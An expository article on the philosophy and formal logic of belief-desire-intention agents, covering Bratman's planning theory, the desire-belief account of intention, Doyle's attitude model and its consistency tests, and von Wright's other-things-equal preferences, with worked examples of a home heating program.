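# Formalising an artificial agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, and the logic of their revision

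## What are beliefs, desires and intentions, and why keep them apart?

Belief, desire and intention are the mental states people most often cite to explain what someone did. To believe something is to take it to be the case, to desire something is to want it to be the case, and to intend something is to be committed to doing it or bringing it about. Philosophers use these states to account for human action, and since the 1980s artificial intelligence researchers have also used them to design *agents*, programs or robots that choose their own actions. Such designs are usually called BDI, short for belief-desire-intention. A formal theory of such an agent has to define each state and specify which combinations the agent can hold at once and how it should change them when it learns something new.

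*Foundations for an Ontology of Belief, Desire and Intention* (Toyoshima, Barton and Grenier, 2020) gives the example of John, who is at home on a winter day, feels cold and wants to get warm. He believes that a button on the heater will start it and that the heater will warm the flat. He forms the intention to push the button and pushes it. With a different belief, the same desire might have led him to put on a sweater. If he had wanted even more to save energy, he might not have acted on his desire to be warm. John forms an intention only once he has finished weighing these considerations against each other.

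Philosophers call beliefs, desires and intentions *attitudes*, and they call what an attitude is about a *proposition*, which is roughly a condition that may or may not hold. John can believe that the heater is on, want it to be on, or intend it to be on, and these are three attitudes to the same proposition. The attitudes differ in what should change when they don't match the world. If John believes the heater is on and it is off, he should change his belief. If he wants it on and it is off, there is nothing wrong with his desire, and he should turn the heater on if he can. Intentions are like desires in this respect, which is one reason some philosophers think an intention is just a kind of desire.

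Philosophers disagree about whether intentions are about propositions. "I intend to go home" seems to have an action as its object, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) points out that attempts to rephrase it with a "that" tend to go wrong. For example, "I intend that I will have got home" suggests that the speaker does not care who gets them there. A defender of propositions can answer with "I intend that I will get home by going home". Most formal theories treat intentions as being about propositions, since a single kind of object makes it much easier to compare what an agent believes with what it intends.

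### Possible worlds, propositions and rankings

The most common way to make propositions precise is to build them out of *possible worlds*. In *Possible Worlds*, Stalnaker (1976) describes a possible world as a way things might have been, which he takes to be a property the world could have had. He argued that such a property can exist without another universe that has it, so we need not accept the philosopher David Lewis's view that other worlds are concrete universes, as real as this one. The formal theories of agents need only Stalnaker's more modest view.

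If we consider only whether the heater in John's flat is on and whether the window is open, there are four possible worlds. The proposition that the heater is on is the set of the two worlds in which it is on. The proposition that the heater is on and the window is shut is the overlap of two such sets, which contains one world. Entailment and conflict can also be defined using sets. One proposition entails another when every world in the first is also in the second, and two propositions conflict when they share no world.

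If a proposition is the set of worlds in which it holds, then two propositions that hold in exactly the same worlds are the same proposition. Every truth of arithmetic holds in all worlds, so on this account there is only one such truth, and whoever believes that two and two make four already believes every theorem of arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Possible Worlds* treats this as a general problem for the approach, because it makes propositions too coarse-grained. Stalnaker accepts the consequence. He thinks it follows from a plausible view of belief and desire as dispositions that show themselves in rational behaviour, and that the apparent paradoxes can be explained away. The consequence remains awkward for a theory of reasoners with limited time, because working out what follows from one's beliefs is a large part of reasoning.

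Attitudes can also compare propositions. An agent may find one thing more likely than another, or want one thing more than another, and Doyle's *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government* (1987) gives all three attitudes a comparative form. Many such rankings are *quasi-orders*. A quasi-order is a relation, such as "at least as good as", that is reflexive (everything is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C). It may leave some pairs unranked. Suppose someone counts one flat as at least as good as another when it costs no more and is no farther from work. A cheap flat near work then ranks above an expensive one far away, but a cheap distant flat and an expensive nearby one are unranked. They are not tied, because any small improvement to one flat would break a tie, whereas taking ten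 euros off the distant flat's rent still leaves the pair unranked.

Decision theorists usually add *completeness*, the condition that an agent can rank every pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates why people doubt it with the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers think a rational person need not be able to make that comparison. Most decision theorists require only that the agent could fill the gaps without breaking any other rule. Transitivity has a stronger defence, known as the money pump. Suppose a woman likes B at least as well as A, and C at least as well as B, but strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, she will swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to get A back. She has acted on her preferences at every step, but she ends up with A again and less money.

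### Choosing with beliefs and desires alone

The orthodox theory of rational choice gets by with two attitudes. It measures beliefs by *probabilities* and desires by *utilities*, numbers for how much the agent values each outcome. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent performs the act:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

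The sum runs over all outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o given act A, and U(o) is the utility of o. A rational agent picks an act with the highest total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with a walker who wonders whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella guarantees 5, while leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella gives 4 and leaving it gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The distances between utilities therefore matter as well as their order. Utilities can represent a ranking of a finite set of options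 only if the ranking is complete and transitive, so no single scale of numbers can represent the flat-hunter's quasi-order, which is incomplete.

What does this picture leave out? One thing is a decision already made. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, notes that people sometimes settle in advance on one of several options that they find equally attractive. Suppose the walker has two routes with the same expected utility and picks the coast path for tomorrow. Her estimate of the weather is what it was, and so are her tastes. If she ran the calculation again she would get the same tie. Yet she books a table at an inn on the coast and stops studying the map of the hills. Something about her has changed, and neither her utilities nor her probabilities for the weather record it. (One of her beliefs has changed, namely her belief about which path she will take. A good part of the dispute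 about intention turns on how much that belief can explain.)

The formula also doesn't distinguish between an effect the agent intends and a side effect she merely foresees. In Bratman's example, a runner intends to run a marathon and knows that it will wear down her sneakers. Both outcomes enter the sum in the same way, but she intends only the run, as her reasoning shows. If she has to be at the track by nine to race, she will work out how to get there by then. She makes no such plans to wear down her sneakers, and if they came through undamaged she would not look for another way to ruin them. In a case that goes back to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a man whose job is to pump water into a house's cistern learns that the water is poisoned and goes on pumping. On the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention, he poisons the household intentionally, although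 he never intended its death. He can therefore do, and be to blame for, more than he intends. An agent's designer needs to know its intentions in particular, because the agent will plan and persist in pursuit of them.

### Bratman's case for a third attitude

Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, concluded from considerations like these that intention is a state distinct from belief and desire. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) develops this into a *planning theory*, in which intentions are parts of larger, mostly unfinished plans. Someone may want to go to the library at noon more than anything else and still be considering a concert. If she intends to go to the library, she has settled the question. She will tend not to reopen it without new information, and she will start to think about how to get there, perhaps by bus.

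Intentions differ from desires most clearly in that a rational agent's intentions must be consistent with each other and with its beliefs, while its desires need not be. Bratman could rationally want to play basketball and finish his paper today while knowing that he had no time for both, but he could not rationally *intend* both. He requires that an agent be able to carry out all its intentions together in a world where its beliefs are true. In terms of possible worlds, there must be at least one world where every proposition the agent intends or believes is true. Bratman gives a practical reason for this requirement. People form plans to coordinate what they do now with what they will do later and with what others do, and a plan that cannot succeed is useless for that.

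The link to computers came through *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), which Bratman wrote with Israel and Pollack, two researchers in artificial intelligence. They start from the fact that thinking takes time. While an agent calculates which act has the highest expected utility, the world may change in ways that spoil the calculation. They also observe that decision theorists take the list of options as given, although somebody has to produce it. In their design, the agent's plans help to generate options and limit how many she has to weigh. A partial plan poses a definite problem. If she has decided to read a certain book today, for example, she needs a way to get it. One component proposes means, such as the library or the bookshop, and another detects unexpected opportunities and threats. Every proposal then goes through a filter that blocks whatever conflicts with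 existing plans. If the agent means to pay for the book in cash, the filter blocks a lunch that would use up all her cash. If she has only decided to buy the book somehow, the lunch gets through, since she might pay by card. The agent weighs only the options that pass the filter.

The filter saves effort only if checking an option for conflict with existing plans takes much less computation than deliberating about it. Bratman and colleagues suggest rough tests, such as whether two actions overlap in time and place, and accept that a rough filter will sometimes let through conflicting options and sometimes block compatible ones. They also add an override, a set of conditions under which the agent considers an option despite the conflict. An override that triggers too easily makes the agent reconsider everything, so its plans save no effort, while one that rarely triggers makes it ignore changes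 that matter. Even a well-tuned agent will sometimes pass over an option it would have chosen after deliberating.

That last admission has troubled philosophers. A policy of sticking to one's plans may work best in the long run, but it is unclear what reason someone has to follow it on a day when reconsidering would clearly do better. Millgram, in a review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, compares this to an old problem about lying. Someone who thinks honesty is a good policy only because of its results seems to have no reason to be honest when a lie would have better ones. Bratman's later answer is that people care about governing their own lives over time, and that keeping to plans is part of doing so. Millgram is not convinced, remarking that plenty of people long for circumstances to sweep them away, and that a battalion commander who carries out someone else's orders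 needs coherent plans just as much as a self-governing person does. The problem seems less worrying for an artificial agent, since its designer has to choose a general policy in advance anyway, and the older appeal to long-run results seems good enough for that.

Another objection concerns the requirement that intentions be consistent. Bratman imagines an ambidextrous player with two video games, one for each hand, each with a target that is hard to hit. The player knows that the games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, but sensibly tries for both to raise the chance of hitting one. Suppose the player hits the first target by skill, and therefore intentionally. If doing something intentionally always required intending it, the player must have intended to hit that target and, by symmetry, the other one too, which would be irrational. Bratman infers that the player intended only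 to try. Hugh McCann, a philosopher of action, replied that this adds intention-like states unnecessarily. One can say instead that the player intends both, and that consistency is a strong presumption which good reasons can outweigh. If McCann is right, a formal theory that forbids conflicting intentions outright is too strict, at least as a theory of people.

### Is an intention only a desire and a belief?

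The planning view has become dominant among philosophers, according to Yaffe (2022) in *What is an intention?* It still has serious opponents. The simplest rival view is that an intention is a strong desire joined to the belief that one will act on it. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, defends a more careful version. On this account, an agent intends a result if she meets three conditions. She desires the result, she believes that a certain situation will arise in which a certain behaviour would make the result more likely, and she is disposed so that this desire and belief will trigger the behaviour, without further practical reasoning, once she thinks the situation has arisen.

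Sinhababu then goes through the features that Bratman thought no such account could explain. Intentions control conduct, but so does a desire combined with a belief about means. Intentions prompt reasoning about how to carry them out, and desires do the same by drawing attention to whatever might satisfy them. People seldom reconsider their intentions, but they also seldom reconsider their beliefs without some prompt, so Sinhababu sees nothing special to explain. It is harder to explain why an intention rules out rival options, which Sinhababu does using beliefs about the future. Mike has no present desire to spend noon at the library, but he believes that by noon he will intend to go there and will go. That belief alone is enough to stop him making other plans for noon. The account also covers cases where intentions waver. Susie has decided to leave Robert and knows exactly how he will plead,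 but she changes her mind when he does. Although she has learned nothing new, seeing him has strengthened a desire.

This is a good reply, and it explains the walker on the coast path rather well, but people can intend to do things they do not expect to do. Bratman describes someone who plans to stop at a bookshop on the way home but does not believe he will, because he knows he tends to go on "automatic pilot" once he is on his bicycle. He would presumably still turn down an invitation to be elsewhere at that hour, even though he lacks the belief that was supposed to rule it out. Sinhababu claims only that people who intend something *usually* believe they will do it, so the case does not refute the claim, but it does suggest that something besides the belief rules out conflicting plans.

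Some philosophers treat an intention as a kind of belief about what one is going to do. Gilbert Harman observed that someone who intends to do something thinks, roughly speaking, that he will do it. Millgram illustrates the point with a man who says his retirement is secure because he plans to win the lottery, which can only be a joke. If intending includes believing, then someone who intends an end but sees that it requires a step he will not take has inconsistent beliefs, and there is no need for separate rules of practical reason. Bratman answers that people can be wrong about their own intentions, so their plans may be inconsistent, and therefore faulty, even when their beliefs are consistent.

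Sinhababu concedes, though, that the desire-belief account is about how human minds happen to work, and that engineers could make artificial intelligences whose intentions are not composed of beliefs and desires. The dispute therefore matters much less to anyone building an agent. Doyle's approach is compatible with this concession, since he treats "belief", "desire" and "intention" as primitive terms and fixes their meaning by stipulating the role each plays in the agent. A designer may store intentions separately because it is useful, even if human intentions turn out to be composed of beliefs and desires.

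The formal theories began to appear within a few years of Bratman's first papers. Doyle finished his report at Carnegie Mellon University in July 1987 and revised it in March 1988, the same year that Bratman, Israel and Pollack published their design. In 1990 Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque published a logic that defines intention in terms of belief, preference, time and action. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) describes this as surprising, because Bratman had argued firmly against reducing intention to other attitudes. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff followed in 1991 with a branching-time logic that has a separate operator for each of the three attitudes. From 2007 on, logicians turned increasingly to revision, and asked how an agent should change its intentions, and its beliefs along with them, when a plan fails or it learns something unexpected.

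## How can one theory represent all three as attitudes toward propositions?

The model in Doyle's 1988 report needs little more than a set of attitudes, a set of possible surroundings, and six functions that give the attitudes their content. Doyle already wanted to treat all the attitudes alike in his doctoral thesis, *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection* (1980). There he designed a program that would treat reasoning as a kind of action, and decide which inferences to make much as it decided what else to do. To do this, the program had to describe its own beliefs, desires and intentions in a single language. The 1988 model also treats the attitudes uniformly, but it does not require such a language. It applies whether an agent stores its attitudes as sentences or in some other form.

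### States, worlds and propositions

Suppose a program runs the heater and the window in John's flat. Let Att be the set of all attitudes the program could hold. The subset of Att it holds at any instant is its *state*. Its history is a sequence of states, one for each tick of a clock, and a state may have more than one possible successor. Doyle does not require every subset of Att to be a possible state, so a designer can exclude some combinations of attitudes from the start.

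A world in this model is a pair (S, E), where S is a state of the agent and E is a state of its environment. A proposition is a set of such pairs. For example, the proposition that John is out is the set of worlds in which he is out. Because S includes the agent's attitudes, propositions can also be about those attitudes. The proposition that the agent believes John is out is the set of worlds in which S includes that belief. The agent can believe either proposition or want it to be true.

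The *internal* part of a proposition P is what it requires of the agent, and the *external* part is what it requires of the environment:

i(P) = {S : (S, E) ∈ P for some E}

e(P) = {E : (S, E) ∈ P for some S}

The proposition that it is raining has a trivial internal part, because the program could be in any state while it rains. The proposition that the program intends to shut the window has a trivial external part if the program could have that intention in any surroundings.

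Splitting a proposition this way can lose information. Suppose the program always believes either that the window is open or that it is shut, and consider the proposition that its belief is correct. This proposition holds when the window is open and the program believes it is open, and when the window is shut and the program believes it is shut. The internal part therefore includes both beliefs, and the external part includes both positions of the window, so neither part excludes anything. The requirement that the belief match the window is lost because each projection discards one half of the world.

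Doyle nevertheless works mostly with internal parts, because he mainly wants to know how an agent reasons about itself. In *The Foundations of Psychology*, Doyle (1991) gives the more general reason that a theory of mind can be realised in a person or a machine only if it refers to a suitably narrow range of things. A program can search its memory to find out whether it holds a certain intention, but it needs a sensor to find out whether it is raining, and the sensor may be wrong.

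### The six attitudes and their contents

Everyday beliefs, desires and intentions are the absolute attitudes, each about a single proposition. Each has a relative counterpart that compares propositions. A *likelihood* is the attitude that some propositions are more likely than others, a *preference* that some are more desirable, and a *priority* that some should be pursued earlier.

These six cover the attitudes that several fields already used. Decision theorists work with likelihoods and preferences, usually as numbers, while philosophers of action work with absolute beliefs and desires and sometimes add intentions. Artificial intelligence researchers of the time used other words for much the same attitudes, such as "facts" for beliefs, "goals" for desires and "agendas" for intentions. Doyle suggested that the main schools in the field concentrated on different pairs of attitudes, with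 logicists studying beliefs and desires, search researchers studying beliefs and utilities, and researchers on procedures studying beliefs and intentions.

A *meaning function* takes an attitude and returns its content. There is one for each type:

β, δ, ι : W × Att → propositions (for beliefs, desires and intentions)

λ, π, ϖ : W × Att → quasi-orders over propositions (for likelihoods, preferences and priorities)

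W, the set of all worlds, appears on the left because the content of an attitude may depend on the circumstances. Suppose the program has a standing intention to do whatever is at the top of a list John keeps on the fridge. Today that means ordering milk, and tomorrow it may mean ringing the plumber, although nothing inside the program has changed. An agent like this uses its environment as a memory, and its internal state alone does not determine what it will do next.

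Six functions are useful because Doyle allows a single stored item to serve as more than one attitude. If an item is only a belief, δ and ι assign it all of W, a condition that every world satisfies.

The program in John's flat might hold these attitudes:

| Type | What the program holds | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The window is open | P_open |
| Likelihood | John is more likely to be out than in | {(P_in, P_out)} ∪ 1 |
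| Desires | The flat is warm; the air is fresh | P_warm; P_fresh |
| Preference | Quiet is better than noise | {(P_noise, P_quiet)} ∪ 1 |
| Intentions | The window is shut; the heater is on | P_shut; P_on |
| Priority | The window comes before the heater | {(P_on, P_shut)} ∪ 1 |

In each pair, the lower-ranked proposition comes first. The 1 stands for all the pairs that rank a proposition equal to itself, which every quasi-order must include. The likelihood in the table ranks only two propositions relative to each other.

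An attitude must contain a pair in both directions to express indifference. Doyle's example is a parent who is neutral about which of several children to please, so the content of the parent's attitude ranks each child's happiness level equally with every other child's. If the content were only 1, it would not compare the children, and the parent would have no view about which to please.

In the definitions so far, β, δ and ι have the same form, since each turns an attitude into a set of worlds. Doyle separates intentions from desires by stipulating their role in acting and making decisions. Vanderveken, in *Formal semantics for propositional attitudes*, instead separates them by their components. He takes belief and desire as primitive and builds the other attitudes by adding conditions. He defines an intention as a desire strong enough to commit the agent to acting on it. Its content must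 be the agent's own present or future action, and the agent must believe it can perform that action.

On Vanderveken's account, anyone who intends something also desires it. Doyle's program could intend to shut the window without any desire to have it shut. The definitions even allow it to intend that the sun should shine, although it would have no way to carry out that intention. Vanderveken's conditions are closer to the ordinary meaning of "intend", but Doyle's looser definition is useful to a designer because it lets an agent continue a task after the desire behind it has gone.

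### Acting on intentions and acting on desires

Doyle uses *volition* for the process by which an agent acts to satisfy its attitudes, and he describes two main forms. In *deliberate* action, the agent repeatedly selects its next intention, selects a method for carrying it out, and carries it out. The simplest case is an ordinary interpreter for a programming language. The instructions serve as intentions, and the interpreter has almost nothing to select because the programmer has already put them in order and each comes with a single method.

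The program in John's flat has two intentions, to shut the window and to turn on the heater, and it gives the window priority. It believes that the window is open, so it needs to act. It could send John a message asking him to shut the window, or it could use its own motor. It considers John more likely to be out than in, so it uses the motor. The motor has a fast, noisy setting and a slow, quiet one, and the program chooses the slow one because it prefers quiet. On the next pass it turns on the heater. The desire for a warm flat has played no part in these steps, although it may well be why the program formed the two intentions.

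In *wanton* action the agent selects a desire, selects an action relevant to satisfying it, performs the action and starts again. Doyle's example of a nearly minimal wanton agent is GPS, a problem-solving program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that used a fixed table to find operations relevant to its goals. If John's program ran this way, it might select the desire for warmth and shut the window, then select the desire for fresh air and open it again, and never get to the heater. Doyle warns that an agent with limited rationality may behave like this, taking first steps toward one thing and then toward another.

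Wanton action can be rational if the agent always picks its strongest desire and the action with the best expected results, while deliberate action can be irrational, as when someone mechanically follows a plan against their better judgement. An agent may also consult both its intentions and its desires and find that they conflict, as a dieter might when looking at a forbidden dessert. People call it strength of will if the dieter follows the intention and weakness of will otherwise.

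John's program acted *in order to* shut the window, not in order to satisfy its preference for quiet, though the way it shut the window did satisfy that preference. It also satisfied its priority by dealing with the window first, and would have frustrated it by starting with the heater. Doyle regards this difference between absolute and relative attitudes as more fundamental than the number of propositions involved. Under either procedure, an agent with preferences and priorities but no desires or intentions would do nothing, because it would have nothing to select at the first step.

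In Doyle's terms, people who act on a preference have also formed a desire or an intention. Someone who prefers sun to rain and moves to Spain, for example, has come to want or intend to live somewhere sunny, and her preference helped her decide where. This seems a fair description, because many people with the same preference never think of moving.

Storing intentions separately also gives the agent a record of which effects it intends, as distinct from side effects such as wear on the window motor. Most planning programs of the period lacked such a record. STRIPS, from 1971, described an action by listing the statements to add to and remove from its picture of the world, but did not mark which of these changes were the action's purpose. When HACKER, a program by Gerald Sussman, corrected its errors, it had to analyse its goals at length to work out which changes it had intended. Doyle thought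 this closely resembled some philosophers' attempts to recover intentions from beliefs and desires.

### When do attitudes conflict?

An ideally rational agent, in Doyle's account, has consistent beliefs, and its likelihoods, preferences and priorities are each consistent as well. (He later considers agents that fall short of this.) The test for absolute beliefs is that at least one world makes all of them true:

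β(S) = ⋂ β(x) ≠ ∅, for all x in S

The intersection has to cover the whole state, because beliefs can be consistent in pairs and still conflict as a group. Suppose the program believes that either the heater or the window motor is broken, that the heater is fine, and that the motor is fine. Any two of these can be true together, but all three cannot.

The test also has to use full propositions. Doyle often simplifies by replacing contents with their internal parts, but doing so here would pass a program that believed both that it was raining and that it was not. Both contents have the same trivial internal part, so the intersection of their internal parts is not empty.

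Absolute desires don't have to pass such a test. John's program may want warmth and fresh air even if it can't have both, which agrees with Bratman's view that a rational agent's desires may conflict.

A single relative attitude cannot be inconsistent, since its content is a quasi-order by definition. Trouble starts when an agent pools several of them. Doyle sorts the pooled comparisons into strict ones, where one proposition ranks below another, and level ones, where two propositions rank equally. He then takes the *transitive closure* of each collection, marked by a star, which means adding the pair (A, C) whenever (A, B) and (B, C) are present, until there is nothing left to add. For likelihoods the result is:

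λ<(S) = (⋃ λ<(x))*

λ~(S) = (⋃ λ~(x))*

The likelihoods are consistent if the first relation is still a strict ranking and no pair belongs to both relations. The tests for preferences and priorities have the same form.

Suppose the program has three preferences about heater settings. The first ranks low (A) below medium (B), the second ranks medium below high (C), and the third ranks low and high as level. The first two imply that low ranks below high. The pair (A, C) is therefore in both the strict relation and the level relation, and the test correctly reports a conflict.

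The test as printed misses some conflicts, however. Suppose an agent ranks proposition A below B, B level with C, C below D, and D level with A. The strict comparisons, A below B and C below D, share no proposition, so closing them adds nothing. The level comparisons, B with C and D with A, share none either, so closing them adds only that each proposition is level with itself. No pair belongs to both relations, so the agent passes the test.

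Yet these preferences are circular. A ranks below B, B ties with C, C ranks below D, and D ties with A, so A ranks below itself. An agent with these preferences is vulnerable to the money pump.

The mistake is to close the two collections separately. If a circle consists of one run of strict steps followed by one run of level steps, each closure reduces its own run to a single step, and the two resulting steps contradict each other. If strict and level steps alternate more than once, neither closure can combine steps across a change of type, so the circle goes undetected. The smallest such circle has four propositions, so a check that used only three would not reveal the problem.

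A better test closes all the comparisons together. Let R be the transitive closure of everything the likelihoods contain, strict and level alike:

R = (⋃ λ(x))*

The likelihoods are consistent if, whenever some attitude in the state ranks P strictly below Q, the pair (Q, P) is not in R. That is, no chain of comparisons may lead from the higher proposition back up to the lower one. The circular agent fails the same test for preferences, because one preference puts A below B while a chain runs from B through C and D to A. Doyle seems to have intended the same condition, since he explains his own test by saying that no two propositions may be both level and strictly ranked in the combined orders.

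The economist Kotaro Suzumura introduced this condition in 1976 under the name "consistency". Gorno and Monteiro (2025), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, call it *strong acyclicity* and prove that several ways of stating it are equivalent. One is that a relation's transitive closure preserves all its strict comparisons. *Theory Szpilrajn*, a file of computer-checked proofs about orders, uses the same requirement in its definition of when one ranking extends another. Gorno and Monteiro also show that a ranking of a countable set of propositions is strongly acyclic exactly when some assignment of numbers to the propositions respects all its strict comparisons and ties.

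The formulation that best suits Doyle's agents uses two lists, one of all the pooled comparisons and one of the strict comparisons among them. Gorno and Monteiro take it from work by Chambers and Echenique, and it forbids any cycle of comparisons that includes a strict one. The separate list of strict comparisons is needed to distinguish conflict from indifference. Suppose one attitude ranks A below B and another ranks B below A. The pooled comparisons then contain the pair in both directions, just as they would if the agent were indifferent between A and B.

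### Instants, histories and equivalent contents

Doyle says his propositions are too simple because they describe the world at a single instant, whereas memories, expectations and intentions are about stretches of time. He says a proper treatment would use sets of possible *histories*, which he leaves to later papers.

This is why Doyle gives no consistency test for absolute intentions. Suppose John's program intends the heater to be on at night and off during the day. If the contents of these intentions are sets of instantaneous worlds, one set contains only worlds with the heater on and the other only worlds with it off, so they share no world even though the plan is sensible. Doyle observes that intentions often conflict only because nothing separates the times they refer to, and that adding priorities can remove the conflict. If the contents were sets of histories, the intersection test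 for beliefs would also work for these intentions, since many histories have the heater on every night and off every day.

Doyle has to go beyond his own definition when he describes how an agent carries out an intention. If x is the intention that the agent has selected and S_t is its present state, the next state must belong to the set

Γ_t = {S : (S_t, S) ∈ ι(x)}

Here ι(x) contains pairs of states, one before the action and one after it, so it no longer fits the definition of a proposition as a set of worlds at an instant. Doyle notes that the theory must then treat intentions as being about histories.

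Even histories may not be enough to represent intentions. Doyle accepts the philosopher John Searle's claim that every intention is partly about itself, because the agent intends the action to result from that very intention. Suppose a gust of wind slams the window before the program starts its motor. The window is shut, as the program intended, but the program has not carried out its intention. Vanderveken likewise holds that most desires are satisfied once the desired thing is the case, whatever caused it, but that someone executes an intention only by acting *because* of it. If circumstances later force him to do what he had intended, he has not executed the intention. A history would show whether the wind or the motor shut the window, but it need not show why the motor started, so Vanderveken adds a separate notion of intentional causation.

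The other limit is that propositions defined as sets of worlds are coarse-grained. In the standard logic of belief, which goes back to Jaakko Hintikka, an agent believes whatever holds in every circumstance compatible with its beliefs. Such an agent believes every necessary truth and, as Vanderveken points out, believes everything if it believes one necessary falsehood.

Doyle's model avoids this result to a considerable extent because a state is a set of attitudes rather than propositions. Two beliefs can have the same content and still be different members of Att, so an agent can hold one without the other. For example, it can store one theorem of arithmetic without storing another.

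The model can't express the difference that the second theorem would make. Doyle compares how much two agents know by comparing the combined contents of their attitudes, so having more attitudes with the same combined content doesn't count as knowing more. By that measure, someone who starts from the axioms of arithmetic and proves a hard theorem knows no more than before. This is hard to reconcile with Doyle's own view that the aim of thinking is to improve one's understanding so that the questions one cares about become easy to answer, since proving a theorem often improves understanding in this way.

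Vanderveken's remedy is to give propositions an internal structure. Each proposition predicates properties or relations of objects that the thinker picks out under certain concepts. Two propositions are the same only if they make the same predications and are true in the same circumstances under every way of assigning objects to those concepts. For example, he contrasts the proposition that his mother is a mother with the proposition that his mother is Gabrielle Louise Albertine Charron. Both are necessarily true, on the view that nobody could have had different parents. But someone who has never heard of her can suppose that Vanderveken's mother is another woman, and under that assignment only the first proposition is true. These contents are as fine-grained as ordinary beliefs seem to be. They also require the theory to specify the concepts that make up each attitude's content, whereas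 Doyle's theory can take any set of worlds as a content.

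## What does it mean to rank one proposition above another?

Doyle's example of a preference is that of someone who ranks sun above rain. But most people who prefer sun would still choose some rainy days over some sunny ones, depending on what else happens. Suppose a woman cares only about the weather and whether she is on holiday, and gives the four possible worlds these utilities:

| | Holiday | Work |
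|---|---|---|
| Sun | 10 | 3 |
| Rain | 6 | 2 |

She has ranked all the worlds, but whether she prefers sun to rain depends on what "prefers" means. If every sunny world has to be better than every rainy one, she doesn't, because a rainy holiday is worth 6 and a sunny day at work only 3. She does prefer sun if it only has to be better when other things are equal, since a sunny holiday is worth more than a rainy one (10 against 6) and a sunny day at work is worth more than a rainy one (3 against 2).

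The answer changes again if she considers what usually comes with the weather. Suppose holidays make up 10% of sunny days and 90% of rainy days, perhaps because her firm closes for the rainy season. The expected utilities are then:

EU(sun) = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7

EU(rain) = 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6

By this measure she prefers rain.

Logicians call the problem of ranking propositions based on a ranking of worlds the *lifting problem*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) describes several solutions. One can compare only the best worlds where each proposition is true, or only the worst. *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* (Lorini 2021) calls these the optimistic and pessimistic views. The woman prefers sun under either view.

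In 1988, Doyle described an agent as preferring the worlds in some propositions to the worlds in others, but he did not settle on how to read this. His description suggests that an agent who prefers sun to rain should prefer every sunny world to every rainy one, which is too strong a condition for most desires. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, give the example of a hungry monkey that wants bananas. It might get them slowly or slip on a peel along the way, so some worlds in which it has bananas are worse than some in which it has none.

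Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991) proved in *A Logic of Relative Desire* that this reading also makes it impossible to weigh several desires against each other. Suppose the program in John's flat wants warmth, fresh air and quiet, and each desire means that every world with the desired thing is at least as good as every world without it. Compare a world that has only warmth with one that has warmth and fresh air but not quiet. Warmth alone is at least as good as quiet alone, because a warm world is at least as good as a cold one. Quiet alone is at least as good as warmth and fresh air, because a quiet world is at least as good as a noisy one. So warmth alone is at least as good as warmth and fresh air, and the program gains nothing from the fresh air. The same argument works for any number of independent desires, so an agent can distinguish only between satisfying all, some or none of them.

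### Other things equal

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright had worked out a better reading in 1963. He explained preferences by the changes a person would choose. Suppose John prefers warmth to quiet. If he has both, he would sooner lose the quiet. If he has neither, he would sooner gain warmth alone than quiet alone. If he has only warmth he would rather keep it than swap, and if he has only quiet he would rather swap. All four cases come down to comparing warmth without quiet and quiet without warmth:

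p > q if and only if (p ∧ ¬q) > (q ∧ ¬p)

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Von Wright also required the preference to hold whatever else is the case. For any unrelated condition r:

p > q if and only if (p ∧ r) > (q ∧ r) and (p ∧ ¬r) > (q ∧ ¬r)

With these principles and transitivity, one can work out which preferences follow from others. Suppose John prefers warmth to cold and quiet to noise. Then he prefers a warm, quiet flat to a warm, noisy one, and a warm, noisy flat to a cold, noisy one. So he prefers warmth to noise, which means preferring warmth without noise to noise without warmth.

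The condition r has to be unrelated to p and q. If p and r are both "the flat is warm", the last part of the principle requires John to prefer a flat that is both warm and not warm over something else. So, unlike in most logics, one can't freely substitute sentences into von Wright's principle.

Doyle and colleagues make "unrelated" precise by defining the *support* of a sentence as the smallest set of basic facts that determines whether it is true. To compare p with q, they take pairs of worlds, one with p but not q and the other with q but not p, that agree on every fact outside the supports of p and q. They write p ≥ q if the world with p is at least as good as the world with q in every such pair. An agent *desires* p if p ≥ ¬p, so an absolute desire is a special case of a relative one.

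The program in John's flat can now treat fresh air as an improvement when the flat is already warm. Its three desires still don't determine whether warmth alone is better than quiet alone. That seems right, since someone can want both without having decided how much of one to give up for the other.

This reading conflicts with Doyle's earlier theory, which requires every preference to be a quasi-order, because the relation ≥ is not always transitive. If p entails q, no world has p without q, so there are no pairs to compare and the definition counts p and q as equally desirable. Every proposition therefore ties with a trivial truth such as "it is raining or it isn't". "The heater is on" and "the window is open" both tie with that truth, but it doesn't follow that the heater being on is as good as the window being open. Doyle and colleagues prove that transitivity does hold among simple statements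 about separate facts. Doyle's tests for consistent preferences add comparisons by transitivity, so a designer using them with this reading would have to restrict which propositions the agent compares. Ranking propositions by their best worlds or by their expected utilities always gives a transitive ranking.

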